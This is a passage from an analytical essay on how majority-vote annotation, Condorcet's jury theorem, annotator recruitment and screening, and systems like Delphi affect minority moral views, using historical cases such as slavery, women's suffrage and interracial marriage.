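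The problem with judging the process is that "less biased" is itself a moral description. A slave owner in Syracuse would have denied that a slave's opinion of slavery mattered, much as most people today would give little weight to a burglar's opinion of the law on burglary. Anyone who runs the test must first decide whose objections count. The test is therefore still circular, though less so than before, because many people on both sides of a dispute already accept that they should listen to those whom a practice harms. The Quakers of 1688, for example, professed the golden rule whether or not they owned slaves.

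Causes are also difficult to establish. Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that many people thought the slave trade and Chinese footbinding immoral long before either ended, and that feelings of honour and shame finally moved them to act. If he is right, the change in practice came later than the change in belief and had a different cause. Historians also cannot treat a protest movement as a sign of learning, since movements can be reactionary, as the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* notes in discussing Anderson's work.

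### If progress is only progress by present standards

Relativists deny that there is any standard outside a culture for comparing its old values with its new ones. The relativist Jesse Prinz says that what people call moral progress is only "moral conversion", which looks like progress because people judge the change by the values they now hold. He allows that abolition may have been an improvement in other respects, such as well-being or consistency. Someone can reject realism without denying moral progress. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, defends the idea of moral progress while arguing that realism cannot explain it.

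If Prinz is right, nobody can fault a gold label from Syracuse for missing a moral fact. People today can still reject the label by their own standards, but they have no similar ground for worrying that people in 2126 will reject today's labels, because that would only be another change in moral values. An anti-realist therefore has little reason to give extra protection to the dissenting views that will eventually prevail.

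A relativist can still object to inconsistency, because that objection uses only the standards people already have. The Germantown petitioners told fellow Quakers that they could not condemn theft and also buy stolen men. Majority voting can create this kind of conflict even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators judge three statements: that it is wrong to buy stolen people, that slaves are stolen people, and that it is wrong to buy slaves. Ann accepts all three. Ben accepts the first but denies that slaves are stolen, so he rejects the third. Carl agrees that slaves are stolen but sees nothing wrong in buying stolen people, so he rejects the third too. By two votes to one, the first two statements are labeled true and the third false, even though it follows from the other two. A relativist can also object to a label that presents a divided community as unanimous.

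### Mill's argument, and an answer that is left out

Eight years before he proposed in parliament that women be given the vote, John Stuart Mill (1859) defended minority opinion in *On Liberty* with an argument that does not depend on knowing which minorities are right. He begins with the possibility that a silenced opinion is true. The people who suppress it feel certain that it is false, but they could be mistaken, and "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". Mill considers the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgment, so they should also be able to suppress opinions that they sincerely believe to be harmful. He replies that relying on an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming its truth in order to prevent such attempts.

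More often, Mill thinks, each side has part of the truth. His example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when educated people admired it without reservation. Mill thinks the popular opinion contained more truth than Rousseau's and much less error, but Rousseau supplied truths it lacked. On large practical questions such as property and equality, Mill would give extra encouragement to whichever side is in the minority at the time, because it represents "the neglected interests".

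Even when the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear anyone challenge it come to hold it as a prejudice and can't give the reasons for it. Eventually they also forget what it means, and it becomes what Mill calls a "dead dogma". His example is Christians who sincerely profess that the poor are blessed and then live by the customs of their class.

Mill also rejects the idea that truth always survives persecution, calling it a "pleasant falsehood" that people have repeated until it became a commonplace. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thinks a true opinion's only advantage is that people will probably keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a favourable moment. For the view in Gregory's sermon, this took more than a thousand years.

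Majority-vote annotation doesn't silence anyone, since the annotator who was outvoted about the lobster can still publish her opinion. Developers therefore don't assume infallibility, in Mill's sense, just by choosing one answer. He would let them act on the best opinion available, as long as "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". A developer meets that condition by keeping the individual votes and letting others challenge the label, but fails it by deleting the votes and then marking a model wrong for giving the outvoted annotator's answer.

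Mill's point about partial truth applies most directly to datasets. The lone annotator may be wrong that boiling the lobster is worse than cancelling dinner and still be right that its pain matters. A gold label loses both claims, while a soft label keeps her 20% share but loses her reason, which Mill would have wanted to keep. His worry about dogma applies to people who use a model, because they may receive a verdict without hearing any opposing case. Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who actually believe them. People can still rediscover an opinion left out of a dataset, provided they continue to form their moral opinions from other sources.

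Mill's argument gives dissenters a right to a hearing. It gives no support to a rule that would make the minority's answer the label.

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

All this would matter less if present majorities had already corrected their serious mistakes. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that they probably have not. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing, closer to death or slavery than to insult, for which many members of a society share responsibility.

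His first of two arguments is an induction from history. Nearly every past society did terrible things that its members considered acceptable, and they felt as confident as people do now. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still crucified people and owned slaves, and had no idea how much progress remained to be made.

The second argument is arithmetical. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of fifteen practices is not catastrophically wrong, and that the fifteen questions are independent. The chance that none of the practices is catastrophically wrong is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is. Williams thinks this understates the danger, because the real list is longer and some possible mistakes exclude each other. For instance, a society might punish criminals too harshly or too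 leniently, but not both.

The result depends heavily on how the fifteen possible mistakes are related. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 75% (fifteen times 5%) if no two could occur together, but only 5% if they always occurred together. Moral opinions tend to cluster, so the true figure could be well below Williams's, and the 95% is an illustration, not a measurement.

Williams anticipates several replies. A relativist will say that a society cannot be wrong by standards it does not hold, but Williams assumes that relativism is false. Others hold that innocent mistakes are always excusable. Williams answers with the case of a sincere Nazi, whose sincerity might reduce the punishment he deserved but could not make his life a moral success. Blame hardly matters for annotation, because a mistaken label has the same effect on the model however innocently people chose it. Another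 reply is that the induction must fail eventually, when some generation gets everything right. Williams expects that generation to have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

Another problem is that Williams condemns past societies by today's values, then concludes that those values are probably mistaken somewhere. A realist can repair the argument by pointing out that different periods have given contradictory answers to the same moral questions, so most periods must have been wrong about something, whichever answers are correct.

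Williams's argument does not identify the mistake, and he lists possible catastrophes on opposite sides of the same issue. For example, abortion may be as serious as murder, or society may wrongly pressure women into accepting the burdens of unplanned pregnancies. He therefore thinks that hedging against each possible error soon fails, and he recommends flexibility instead. He criticises the Americans who put prohibition into the Constitution, where a better-informed majority could not easily remove it, and he favours laws that expire unless people renew them. The equivalent for a dataset would be to put a date on every moral label, keep the votes behind it and ask new annotators after a fixed number of years. Developers still would not know which dissenters were right, but they could replace a mistaken label more easily.

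### Beings that lost their standing

Many accounts of moral progress describe an expanding circle of concern, from family to nation to all human beings and finally to animals. If that pattern is reliable, the views most likely to be vindicated are those that extend concern furthest. Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that the pattern appears only because people leave out what has been excluded. Gods, spirits and sacred places once had some of the strongest claims on human conduct and now have almost none in Western societies. The claims of the dead have also weakened greatly. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul, and provided for ten chaplains. The essay quotes Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who reported that it had one chaplain left and said two prayers a year for its founder.

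One reply is that people changed their minds about facts. C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, observed that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, and that sparing witches is no moral advance for people who do not believe witches exist. Changed beliefs probably also explain most of the neglect of gods. But some of the apparent growth in moral concern may also come from changed beliefs about facts, or from greater safety, which would shorten the list of successes. Gwern suspects that the United States stopped executing traitors because traitors can no longer do it much harm.

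Other examples are harder to explain away. The college accepted Wykeham's money on his terms, and a person can think promises to the dead are binding without believing in purgatory. The treatment of prisoners is a clearer example, since nobody doubts that prisoners exist. The essay cites an estimate that at least fifty thousand men are in solitary confinement in the United States on any given day. It adds that early American Quakers, who had planned prisons around solitary confinement, gave up the idea because of what isolation did to the inmates. Whether the treatment of fetuses is a loss or a gain depends on the question in dispute.

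Gwern asks whether the moral circle is expanding or only shifting. The examples do not prove that it is only shifting, because they don't show that the losses matter as much as the end of slavery. They do show that a developer can't score an aggregation rule by how many kinds of being its labels protect. They also expose a gap in the working definition, which covers minority views that became majority views but leaves out views that lost their majority. Someone who now believes that neglecting the dead is a grave wrong holds a view that most people once held, and an annotation panel would outvote him just as it would outvote someone whose view later became the majority's.

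### What a case must show

None of the ways out of the circle removes it entirely, but together they suggest a stricter definition than later popularity. For the purpose of a back-test, a view should count as vindicated only if it meets four conditions:

1. Less than half of the people whom a researcher could realistically have asked at the time held the view, on a question stated in advance.
2. Later people accept the same moral claim, apply it to the earlier period, and did not come to it merely by ceasing to believe in something like witches.
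3. The acceptance is broad enough to include most members of the groups that once resisted the view, and has lasted for about a generation.
4. There is evidence, apart from the number of people who agree, that opinion changed at least partly because people heard from those affected, corrected a factual error or noticed that they were applying their own principles unequally.

Opposition to slavery meets these conditions, although for Gregory and the Germantown signers the evidence for the first condition is historians' judgment. Support for women's suffrage also meets them. Women campaigned for the vote themselves, and parliament extended it to them on equal terms after ten years of a more limited version. Approval of interracial marriage meets them a little less certainly, because polls do not record why people changed their minds. But in 1968 a majority of non-white Americans already approved,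 and white Americans, whose customs and laws had kept the groups apart, later moved towards their view.

Acceptance of same-sex relations meets the conditions only provisionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar credit much of the change to people noticing inconsistencies in their own moral judgments, which would satisfy the fourth condition. But American acceptance has fallen since 2022, mostly among Republicans. Eugenics fails the fourth condition and prohibition fails the third, so both can serve as controls. If an aggregation rule would have preserved abolitionist views, the back-test should also check how much weight it would have given to eugenics and prohibition. The claims of farmed animals can't be scored yet, and counting them as a success or a failure would only record the opinion of the back-test's author.

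## Majority vote, and a moral classifier built on it

Majority vote is the easiest rule to back-test because its effect on a minority view can be calculated. Suppose a share *q* of a large pool of annotators holds the minority view on a yes-or-no moral question. A developer draws five annotators at random from the pool, and each answers honestly and independently. The minority view becomes the gold label only if at least three of the five hold it.

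### The chance that a minority wins

The chance that three particular panel members hold the view and the other two do not is *q*³(1 − *q*)², and there are ten ways to pick the three. There are five ways to pick four members and one way to pick all five. The minority's total chance of winning is therefore

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

For a panel of any odd size *n*, the chance is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*.

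In 1958, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. With *q* = 0.04, the chance that a panel of five produces an approving label is about 0.06%, or one panel in 1,660. By 1968, approval had risen to 20%, which raises the chance to 5.8%. In 2001, 40% of Americans found gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable, and at that level the chance is still only 31.7%.

| Share holding the view | One annotator | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 | Panel of 101 |
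|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (interracial marriage, US, 1958) | 4% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.0002% | almost 0 |
| 20% (interracial marriage, US, 1968) | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% | almost 0 |
| 27% (votes for women, House of Commons, 1867) | 27% | 17.9% | 12.6% | 4.9% | almost 0 |
| 40% (same-sex relations, US, 2001) | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 2.1% |

Using more annotators per item is usually considered a sign of quality, but on disputed moral questions it also makes the majority-vote label less likely to match the minority view. The split in a larger panel tends to be closer to the split in the annotator pool, where the minority has less than half.

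Suppose a developer in 1958 had collected 1,000 items whose labels all depended on whether interracial marriage was acceptable, with five annotators for each. About 200 of the 5,000 votes would have been approving, and about 185 panels would have included at least one person who approved. A majority vote would have left an expected 0.6 approving labels. This loss comes from the vote rather than from keeping only one label per item, because asking one randomly chosen person about each item would have produced about 40 approving labels, the same 4% as in the pool.

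When one annotator labels each item, no other votes can correct that person's mistakes. Single annotation also preserves the minority's share only if the developer draws a new person for each item. When the same three people judge every item, as they did for each dialect in Bazaid and Zubiaga's dataset, a view that 20% of the annotator pool holds has about a 10% chance of prevailing throughout the dataset and a 90% chance of almost never appearing.

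The choice of pool can matter more than the size of the panel. In 1968, a panel of five American adults chosen at random would have had a 5.8% chance of approving of interracial marriage by majority vote. Among non-white adults, 56% approved, so a panel of five of them would have approved about 61% of the time.

The formula does not account for a view's merits. If 2% of Americans wanted to ban alcohol in 1892, as the Prohibition Party's vote suggests, their view would have won about one in 13,000 five-person panels. In 1937, opponents of compulsory sterilisation were at most a third of the public and would have won at most about 21% of such panels, so most labels would have favoured sterilisation. Developers can change these odds by weighting votes or dropping items on which the panel splits, but many datasets use a plain vote count.

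### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for majority vote goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet assumed that a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct however people vote. Each voter has the same chance *p*, greater than one half, of choosing the correct answer. The voters are also independent, so learning that one is right does not change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the chance that a majority vote gives the correct answer increases with the size of the panel and approaches certainty.

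If votes are independent and each has the same chance *p* of being right, the share of correct votes settles near *p* as the number of votes grows. Because *p* is more than half, a large majority vote is very likely to be right. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right 68.3% of the time with five voters and 97.9% of the time with 101.

Subtracting the last row of the table from 100% gives those figures, because the theorem and the erasure of minority views come from the same calculation. If the 40% are wrong, a large panel almost always removes their error. If they are right, an annotator chosen at random has a 40% chance of being right, which is better than any panel's. A panel of 101 finds the correct answer only 2.1% of the time.

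Whether a large panel's majority is likely to be right therefore depends on whether *p* is above or below one half. For pictures of cats, researchers can find out by testing annotators on pictures whose contents they have checked in some other way. For a moral question, *p* is the share of the pool that holds the correct view, so nobody can calculate it without first deciding which view is correct. In 1958, two people could have applied the theorem correctly to interracial marriage and reached opposite conclusions. Someone who sided with the majority would have put *p* at about 0.96 and concluded that a large panel was almost certain to be right, while someone who sided with the 4% would have put it at 0.04 and concluded that the panel was almost certain to be wrong.

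Competence depends on the kind of question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. People who are usually right about guilt and innocence may still be wrong in most trials where a lying witness seems honest. So a developer who measures annotators' moral competence on questions that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether murder is wrong, can't assume that it carries over to other questions. A citizen of Syracuse could have been right about murder, theft and broken promises and wrong about every question that involved a slave.

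### Shared upbringing and shared interest

The assumption of independence is no safer. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Anything that influences several votes at once is a common cause, and it tends to make those voters right or wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who study the mathematics of group decisions, call the independence assumption "notoriously violated".

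Common causes influence people's answers to moral questions especially strongly. The members of parliament who voted on women's suffrage in 1867 were all men, who would keep their monopoly on the vote if the proposal failed. Most had also grown up with the same idea of a woman's place. The 196 votes against the proposal were therefore much weaker evidence than 196 independent judgments would have been.

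Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's theorem with a more modest one, under which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". They assume that the common causes help voters more often than they mislead them, and that votes are independent given those causes. Larger groups then still do better, but their chance of being right levels off below certainty, at the probability that the common causes favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

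An example with invented numbers shows what this means for a dataset. Suppose a society's customs point people towards the right answer on 90% of moral questions, and each person has an 80% chance of answering those correctly. On the other 10%, the customs mislead people, and each person has a 20% chance of being right. Across all the questions, a single annotator is right 74% of the time, a panel of five about 85%, and an enormous panel 90%. A developer who could check overall accuracy would conclude that bigger panels are better.

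On questions where custom misleads people, however, the chance of a correct label falls from 20% with one annotator to about 6% with five, and to almost zero with a very large panel. Slavery in Syracuse was presumably one of these questions. Majority vote can therefore make a moral dataset more accurate overall while removing the few correct labels on the questions where its society is most mistaken.

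The theorem requires a correct answer that exists before the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can be a social fact rather than a moral truth of the kind realists believe in. One such fact is what most people in the pool think. A randomly chosen annotator holds the majority view with a probability above one half by definition, so the theorem applies, and majority vote is a sound way to find out what most people believe. The central dispute over Delphi is whether a developer may then present the result as a moral verdict.

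### What Delphi learned from

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi in 2021, with a website where anyone could type in an action and receive a judgment of it. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday rules of thumb. Another 144,000 come from Moral Stories, a set of short narratives; 28,000 from Social Bias Frames, a dataset of offensive posts; and 21,000 from ETHICS, which contains deliberately clear-cut cases.

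The total overstates the number of separate opinions because the developers turned statements into questions, combined actions with different amounts of context, and reversed judgments by rule. For example, if a worker wrote that it is kind to protect others' feelings, the developers could add the statement that doing so is rude, with the answer "no". They then further trained an 11-billion-parameter language model, which some of them had earlier trained on common-sense questions, to reproduce the judgments.

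Delphi adjusts its answers to context. It labels killing a bear "wrong," killing a bear to save a child "okay," and killing a bear to please a child "wrong." On new examples from the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, both general language models. GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its prompt included thirty examples, so part of its deficit came from a prompt that didn't show what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

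Trained on 0.1% of the examples, or roughly 1,400, Delphi scored 86.9% on an automatic version of the test, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of them. The small gap suggests that a model can predict most of the answers from widely shared norms. A model with a high overall score can still do poorly on disputed items, which may be only a small part of the test.

### Where the votes came in

*A Word on Machine Ethics*, an early critique by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), describes the Norm Bank as if a majority of three workers had set its labels. According to the journal article, Jiang and colleagues used the three-person vote to test the model. They asked three workers whether each of its answers to 1,000 test examples was plausible, and used the majority's judgment. The training labels came unchanged from the older datasets. In Social Chemistry, by far the largest of these, individual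 workers had read about a situation and written a rule of thumb that included a judgment.

Most of Delphi's training data therefore resembles the case of one annotator per item, in which a minority keeps its share on average. But the share is probably smaller here, because a worker asked for a social norm may write down the norm and leave out her objection to it, and because ETHICS uses clear-cut cases, which excludes most live disputes.

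Any remaining dissent can still disappear when the model answers. Suppose the developers had worked in 1958 and hired a representative sample of Americans. About 4% of those who wrote about interracial marriage would have approved of it. A model that learned this proportion perfectly would give approval a 4% probability, and if it always returned its most likely answer, it would return disapproval every time. Such a model behaves like a majority vote by a very large panel, even though nobody voted on the training labels.

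The model would then have scored higher by disapproving. If workers accepted only answers they agreed with, a panel of three would have passed a disapproving answer 99.5% of the time and an approving one 0.5% of the time. In the real test, approving answers would probably have passed more often, because a worker can find an answer plausible without agreeing with it. Even so, a developer who chose between models by this score would favour the one closer to majority opinion.

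Jiang and colleagues built a second test from difficult questions that people typed into the website. Five annotators judged each question, and a majority vote set the gold label. The developers separated the questions on which all five agreed, which they called certain, from the ambiguous ones and reported results for each group. But unanimity among five people is weak evidence of a consensus. When 4% of the pool dissents, about 82% of panels are unanimous, so most questions about interracial marriage would have counted as certain in 1958. Even with 20% dissenting, about a third of panels would be unanimous.

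Delphi's developers treated disagreement differently when they trained an improved version, Delphi+. They asked at least three annotators to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the website, and they kept conflicting corrections as separate training examples.

### Errors the developers found

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi mostly reflects the views of educated white workers in the United States in this century. For example, it labels eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean. Some of its other errors do not come from the annotators' opinions. Delphi labeled genocide acceptable "if it creates jobs", but hardly any annotator would have agreed, so preserving every dissenting vote in the dataset would not have prevented that error.

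To test Delphi for prejudice, the developers used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the standard instead of majority opinion. They combined 38 rights from the declaration with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, and counted every denial of a right as an error. Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements, and on about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the developers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi+ had overall error rates of 0.7% with the original wording and 0.1% with "should".

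The effect of that one word matters for interpreting Delphi's answers. When Delphi outputs that poor people have no right to own property, a user who sees only that answer cannot tell whether it reflects how the world treats poor people or a belief that they deserve no better.

### Whether a verdict can merely describe

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to predicting moral judgments at all, and think that greater accuracy would not make it safe. A survey describes what people think, but a moral judgment ranks one action or state of the world above another. In their view, a system that produces moral judgments therefore prescribes, even if its developers intended only to describe. They add that Delphi's developers called the training data a "moral textbook" for machines, which would be unnecessary for a purely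 descriptive model.

Talat and colleagues also argue against treating the average moral judgment as correct. They contrast moral questions with a famous contest in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Anyone can check an ox's weight, they argue, but a moral question has no comparable answer. The average moral judgment often reflects the status quo. In parts of Europe, for instance, most people hold prejudiced views of the Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could acquire the same prejudice.

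They also argue that a society's ethics changes when people dissent from accepted views and debate them, as happened with slavery and the acceptance of gay people. They call a model that turns existing judgments into norms "populism without democracy", because it relies on majority opinion but gives nobody a chance to respond.

For yes-or-no labels, the problem that Talat and colleagues call "the tyranny of the mean" comes mostly from rounding rather than averaging. If four of five annotators call an action wrong, the average judgment is 0.8, and the dissent is still visible. It disappears only when a developer rounds 0.8 up to "wrong". (Averaging has problems of its own in the reward models used to train chat models.) Talat and colleagues' wider point still holds, because neither an average of 0.8 nor a majority proves that an action is wrong.

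History supports Talat and colleagues' argument about dissent. The Germantown petition failed, but Quakers changed their rules on slavery after decades of further argument. Delphi does not prevent anyone from arguing. Its developers let researchers request the Norm Bank and have published the code, which partly meets Mill's demand that people keep the means of correcting an opinion at hand. But a person who types a question into the website does not see the judgments behind the answer or the reasons of anyone who disagreed. Talat and colleagues argue that such answers weaken moral debate, but they do not test how far this happens in practice.

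Moral output can describe views without prescribing them, so their claim that it always prescribes is too strong. A person can accept the statement "Most American workers we asked in 2020 called this wrong" without changing her own view. Delphi's developers have compared their work to opinion surveys such as the World Values Survey, whose organisers report moral views without endorsing them. But those organisers also state whom they asked, when, and how many gave each answer. Delphi returns "it's wrong" without any of these details. Its developers could make the output an honest description by adding them.

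Even then, other people could use the model to prescribe. Jiang and colleagues had Delphi pick the most morally positive of the candidate sentences for a story, and some of them, with other researchers, have used it to steer the players in a text-based game away from harmful actions. In such uses, a prediction of what annotators would say determines what a machine does. A Delphi trained on the opinions of white Southerners in 1850 would probably have steered stories away from having characters help a fugitive slave.

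### The developers' reply

In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues repeat that they are predicting people's judgments without necessarily endorsing them, and that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide". These statements establish what they intended, but they are a weaker answer to the objection, which is about what the system does regardless of intent. The website carried a similar warning against using its output as advice for people, and Talat and colleagues already knew of it when they wrote their first critique.

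The developers also answer critics who think machine morality is hopeless because people disagree so deeply. They cite research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between the moral systems of different societies, and they conclude that machines may be able to learn what is widely shared. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks morality is only personal, but it does not address the objection about the status quo, because Talat and colleagues worry about what people agree on as well as what they disagree on. Comparing societies would be a good way to confirm that murder is wrong, but it would not have shown that slavery was wrong in 379, when many societies practised it.

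A better argument in the article is that developers who don't train a system on many people's judgments have to choose its moral principles themselves. Jiang and colleagues think that learning from examples keeps their own values out of the system as far as possible. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that make no moral judgments and are safe in the way that a car with seat belts is safe. But millions of people already use chatbots to help them make decisions, and the test of GPT-4 showed that a general language model gives moral verdicts whether or not anyone builds a system like Delphi.

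The most substantial part of the reply is a proposal to combine people's judgments with principles. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that one could find patterns in many people's moral judgments, and argued twenty years later that principles of justice must also correct those judgments. Olson, who sides with the critics, reaches a similar conclusion in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*. He writes that a purely descriptive model must "get lucky with ethical inputs", so a system needs some basic norms that do not depend on what people tell it.

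Jiang and colleagues built a system called Delphi-Hybrid, which breaks an action into parts and collects Delphi's judgments of the action, its parts and several paraphrases. It adds judgments based on ten general rules, such as not killing and not causing pain. A program then finds the largest consistent set of judgments, and a majority vote among them decides the answer. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on the difficult questions from the website but fell by 2.0 points on the Norm Bank.

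Both figures measure agreement with annotators, so they cannot show whether the principles would support a view that the annotators reject. The design gives some reason to doubt that they would. Each of Delphi's predictions about the whole action has three times the weight of a rule. The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who was trying to describe the morality that most thoughtful people already use. One rule is to obey the law, which in Syracuse would have counted in favour of the slave owner.

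A principle can still help when a society has accepted it but does not apply it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, includes a right to marry without any limitation due to race. A developer in 1958 could have used it, without knowing the future, to reject the label "wrong" for interracial marriage, even though only 4% of Americans approved of it. The Germantown petitioners used the golden rule in much the same way. But the Declaration does not mention sexual orientation or animals, and a developer who decides that it should overrule the annotators gives up the neutrality that was the reason for counting votes.

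## Choosing, screening and weighting the annotators

A minority view's share of the pool determines its chance in a majority vote only if the developer draws annotators at random, asks for their own opinions, counts their votes equally and keeps every item. Few developers do all of this. Developers recruit some people more easily than others, tell annotators how to label, drop those who look unreliable, give the rest unequal weight and delete items on which the panel splits. Any of these steps can remove a minority moral view, even if the vote itself is fair.

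### Who is in the pool

Recruitment can greatly change how a panel labels a moral question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people in a slave society are slaves, and that 90% of the slaves and 5% of the free people think slavery is wrong. Then 47.5% of the population opposes slavery, and a random panel of five would label it wrong by majority vote about 45% of the time. If the developer recruits only free people, that falls to about 0.1%. The people most affected were also absent from the Quaker meetings of 1688 and the House of Commons in 1867, and mostly absent from the 1937 poll on sterilisation.

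Modern developers usually exclude people without intending to. Munir and colleagues, who reviewed 346 papers on annotation, found that most of the research still relies on richer countries. They report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and that most annotation tasks are unusable on one. They also cite a finding that 42% of experiments drop minorities while preparing the data, because the groups are too small to analyse.

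For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited much more widely, asking 4,309 people in 21 countries, with at least 500 from each of eight world regions, to rate how offensive social media comments were. Each comment received at least three ratings from every region. One comment asked whether growing American support for "adultery (abortion, same sex marriage, even theft)" changes God's law. The combined label was "offensive" in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region, and "not offensive" in Western Europe, Oceania, East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The ratings don't show whether people thought the comment insulted gay people, believers or someone else. But a developer who had recruited in only one of these regions would have had a majority label without learning that four other regions gave the opposite one.

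Even this pool excluded many people, because Davani and colleagues recruited through an online survey panel and accepted only those who reported good English. In many countries, that requirement probably selects for schooling as well. They acknowledge that the participants may not represent their regions. They chose not to ask about sexual orientation because the question is sensitive, so nobody can use the dataset to check whether gay annotators judged comments about gay people differently.

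Annotators' politics matter too. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens cite research in which conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. To try to deal with this, one collection of American news articles used 854 annotators matched to the country's population in gender and political affiliation. This matching makes a pool more like an opinion poll, in which a minority view appears at roughly its true share.

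Balancing a pool of annotators by country does not balance it by moral outlook. Davani and colleagues sorted their annotators into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, and no cluster matched a region.

### When the annotator is a model

AI models are increasingly the first to label an item. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people who write labels to people who check a model's labels, and then to projects that use no human annotators at all. Checking is a limited safeguard because people are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree, and they can check only a few of the examples in a dataset of millions. If a model in 1958 had labeled interracial marriage as wrong, and half of the 4% who approved of it had let that label stand, the chance of a panel of five voting to approve would have fallen from one in 1,660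 to about one in 13,000.

A model could in principle stand in for dissenting annotators if it could predict how many people would disagree and what they would say. Research so far suggests models are poor at this. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real moral dilemmas. The models matched human judgments when most people agreed, but failed to capture the range of opinion when people were divided, and they appealed to a narrower set of values. Prompting them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites another 2026 study, which found across several tasks that language models generally struggle to predict human disagreement. Newer models may do better, but developers can easily overlook the problem because AI annotators tend to agree with each other more than people do. *Neither Valid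 nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that this agreement can hide the disagreement that matters most on contested subjects such as hate speech.

The tests that developers use to approve AI annotators can make this worse. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. In a simulation with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, models that followed the larger group usually passed, but those that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. The paper treats this as correct when the aim is to preserve what annotators share, and recommends other versions of the test for representing each group. Under the standard version, a model that perfectly reproduced the Germantown petitioners' judgments would probably have failed as an annotator of Quaker opinion in 1688.

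### What the instructions ask

Researchers call guidelines prescriptive if they set the standard for the answer and descriptive if they ask for the annotator's own view. Davani and colleagues used both kinds. They gave half of their annotators a definition of extremely offensive language as profanity or rude, vulgar language meant to insult a person or group, and let the other half rely on their own idea of offensiveness. An annotator who follows that definition closely might not flag a politely worded argument that some group deserves fewer rights, even if she finds it far worse than swearing.

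*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends choosing between removing and recording disagreement according to how subjective the task is. It advises developers to fix disagreement that comes from mistakes or an unclear task, and to record disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs. But a clearer guideline removes both kinds of disagreement. If annotators disagree about whether boiling a lobster alive is cruel, a developer can end the disagreement by adding "cruelty means harm to people or pets" to the guideline. The labels will then agree, but only because the guideline's author has settled the moral question.

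That power can also help a minority, because prescriptive instructions replace the annotators' opinions with those of whoever writes the instructions. A guideline based on the Germantown petition, which told annotators to treat buying a captive as buying stolen goods, would have produced antislavery labels from annotators who owned slaves. But a guideline written by leading experts on heredity in 1937 might well have favoured sterilisation.

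A third kind of instruction asks annotators to report what other people think. For part of the ETHICS dataset, a collection of moral judgments that Delphi's developers also used, annotators ranked situations as "a typical person from the US" would. An opponent of slavery in ancient Syracuse given the equivalent instruction would truthfully have answered that a typical citizen saw nothing wrong with it, and his own opinion would not have entered the data. Annotators sometimes report other people's views without being told to. Munir and colleagues describe annotators in poorer countries who hide their own views and guess what the client wants, because the client may refuse to pay for an unexpected answer.

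### Removing people who disagree

Most projects screen out careless workers, and they need to. Davani and colleagues mixed five control questions, all about plainly inoffensive comments, into each person's forty items and removed anyone who failed any of them. This catches people who click at random, but an annotator who answers each control question correctly 95% of the time still has about a 23% chance of being removed.

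Screening annotators with control questions is reasonable as long as nobody could sincerely disagree with the expected answer. Developers of moral datasets tend to take these questions from cases that seem beyond dispute in their own society. A Syracusan developer might have asked whether it is wrong to help a neighbour's slave escape. Among annotators who answered carefully, only opponents of slavery would have failed.

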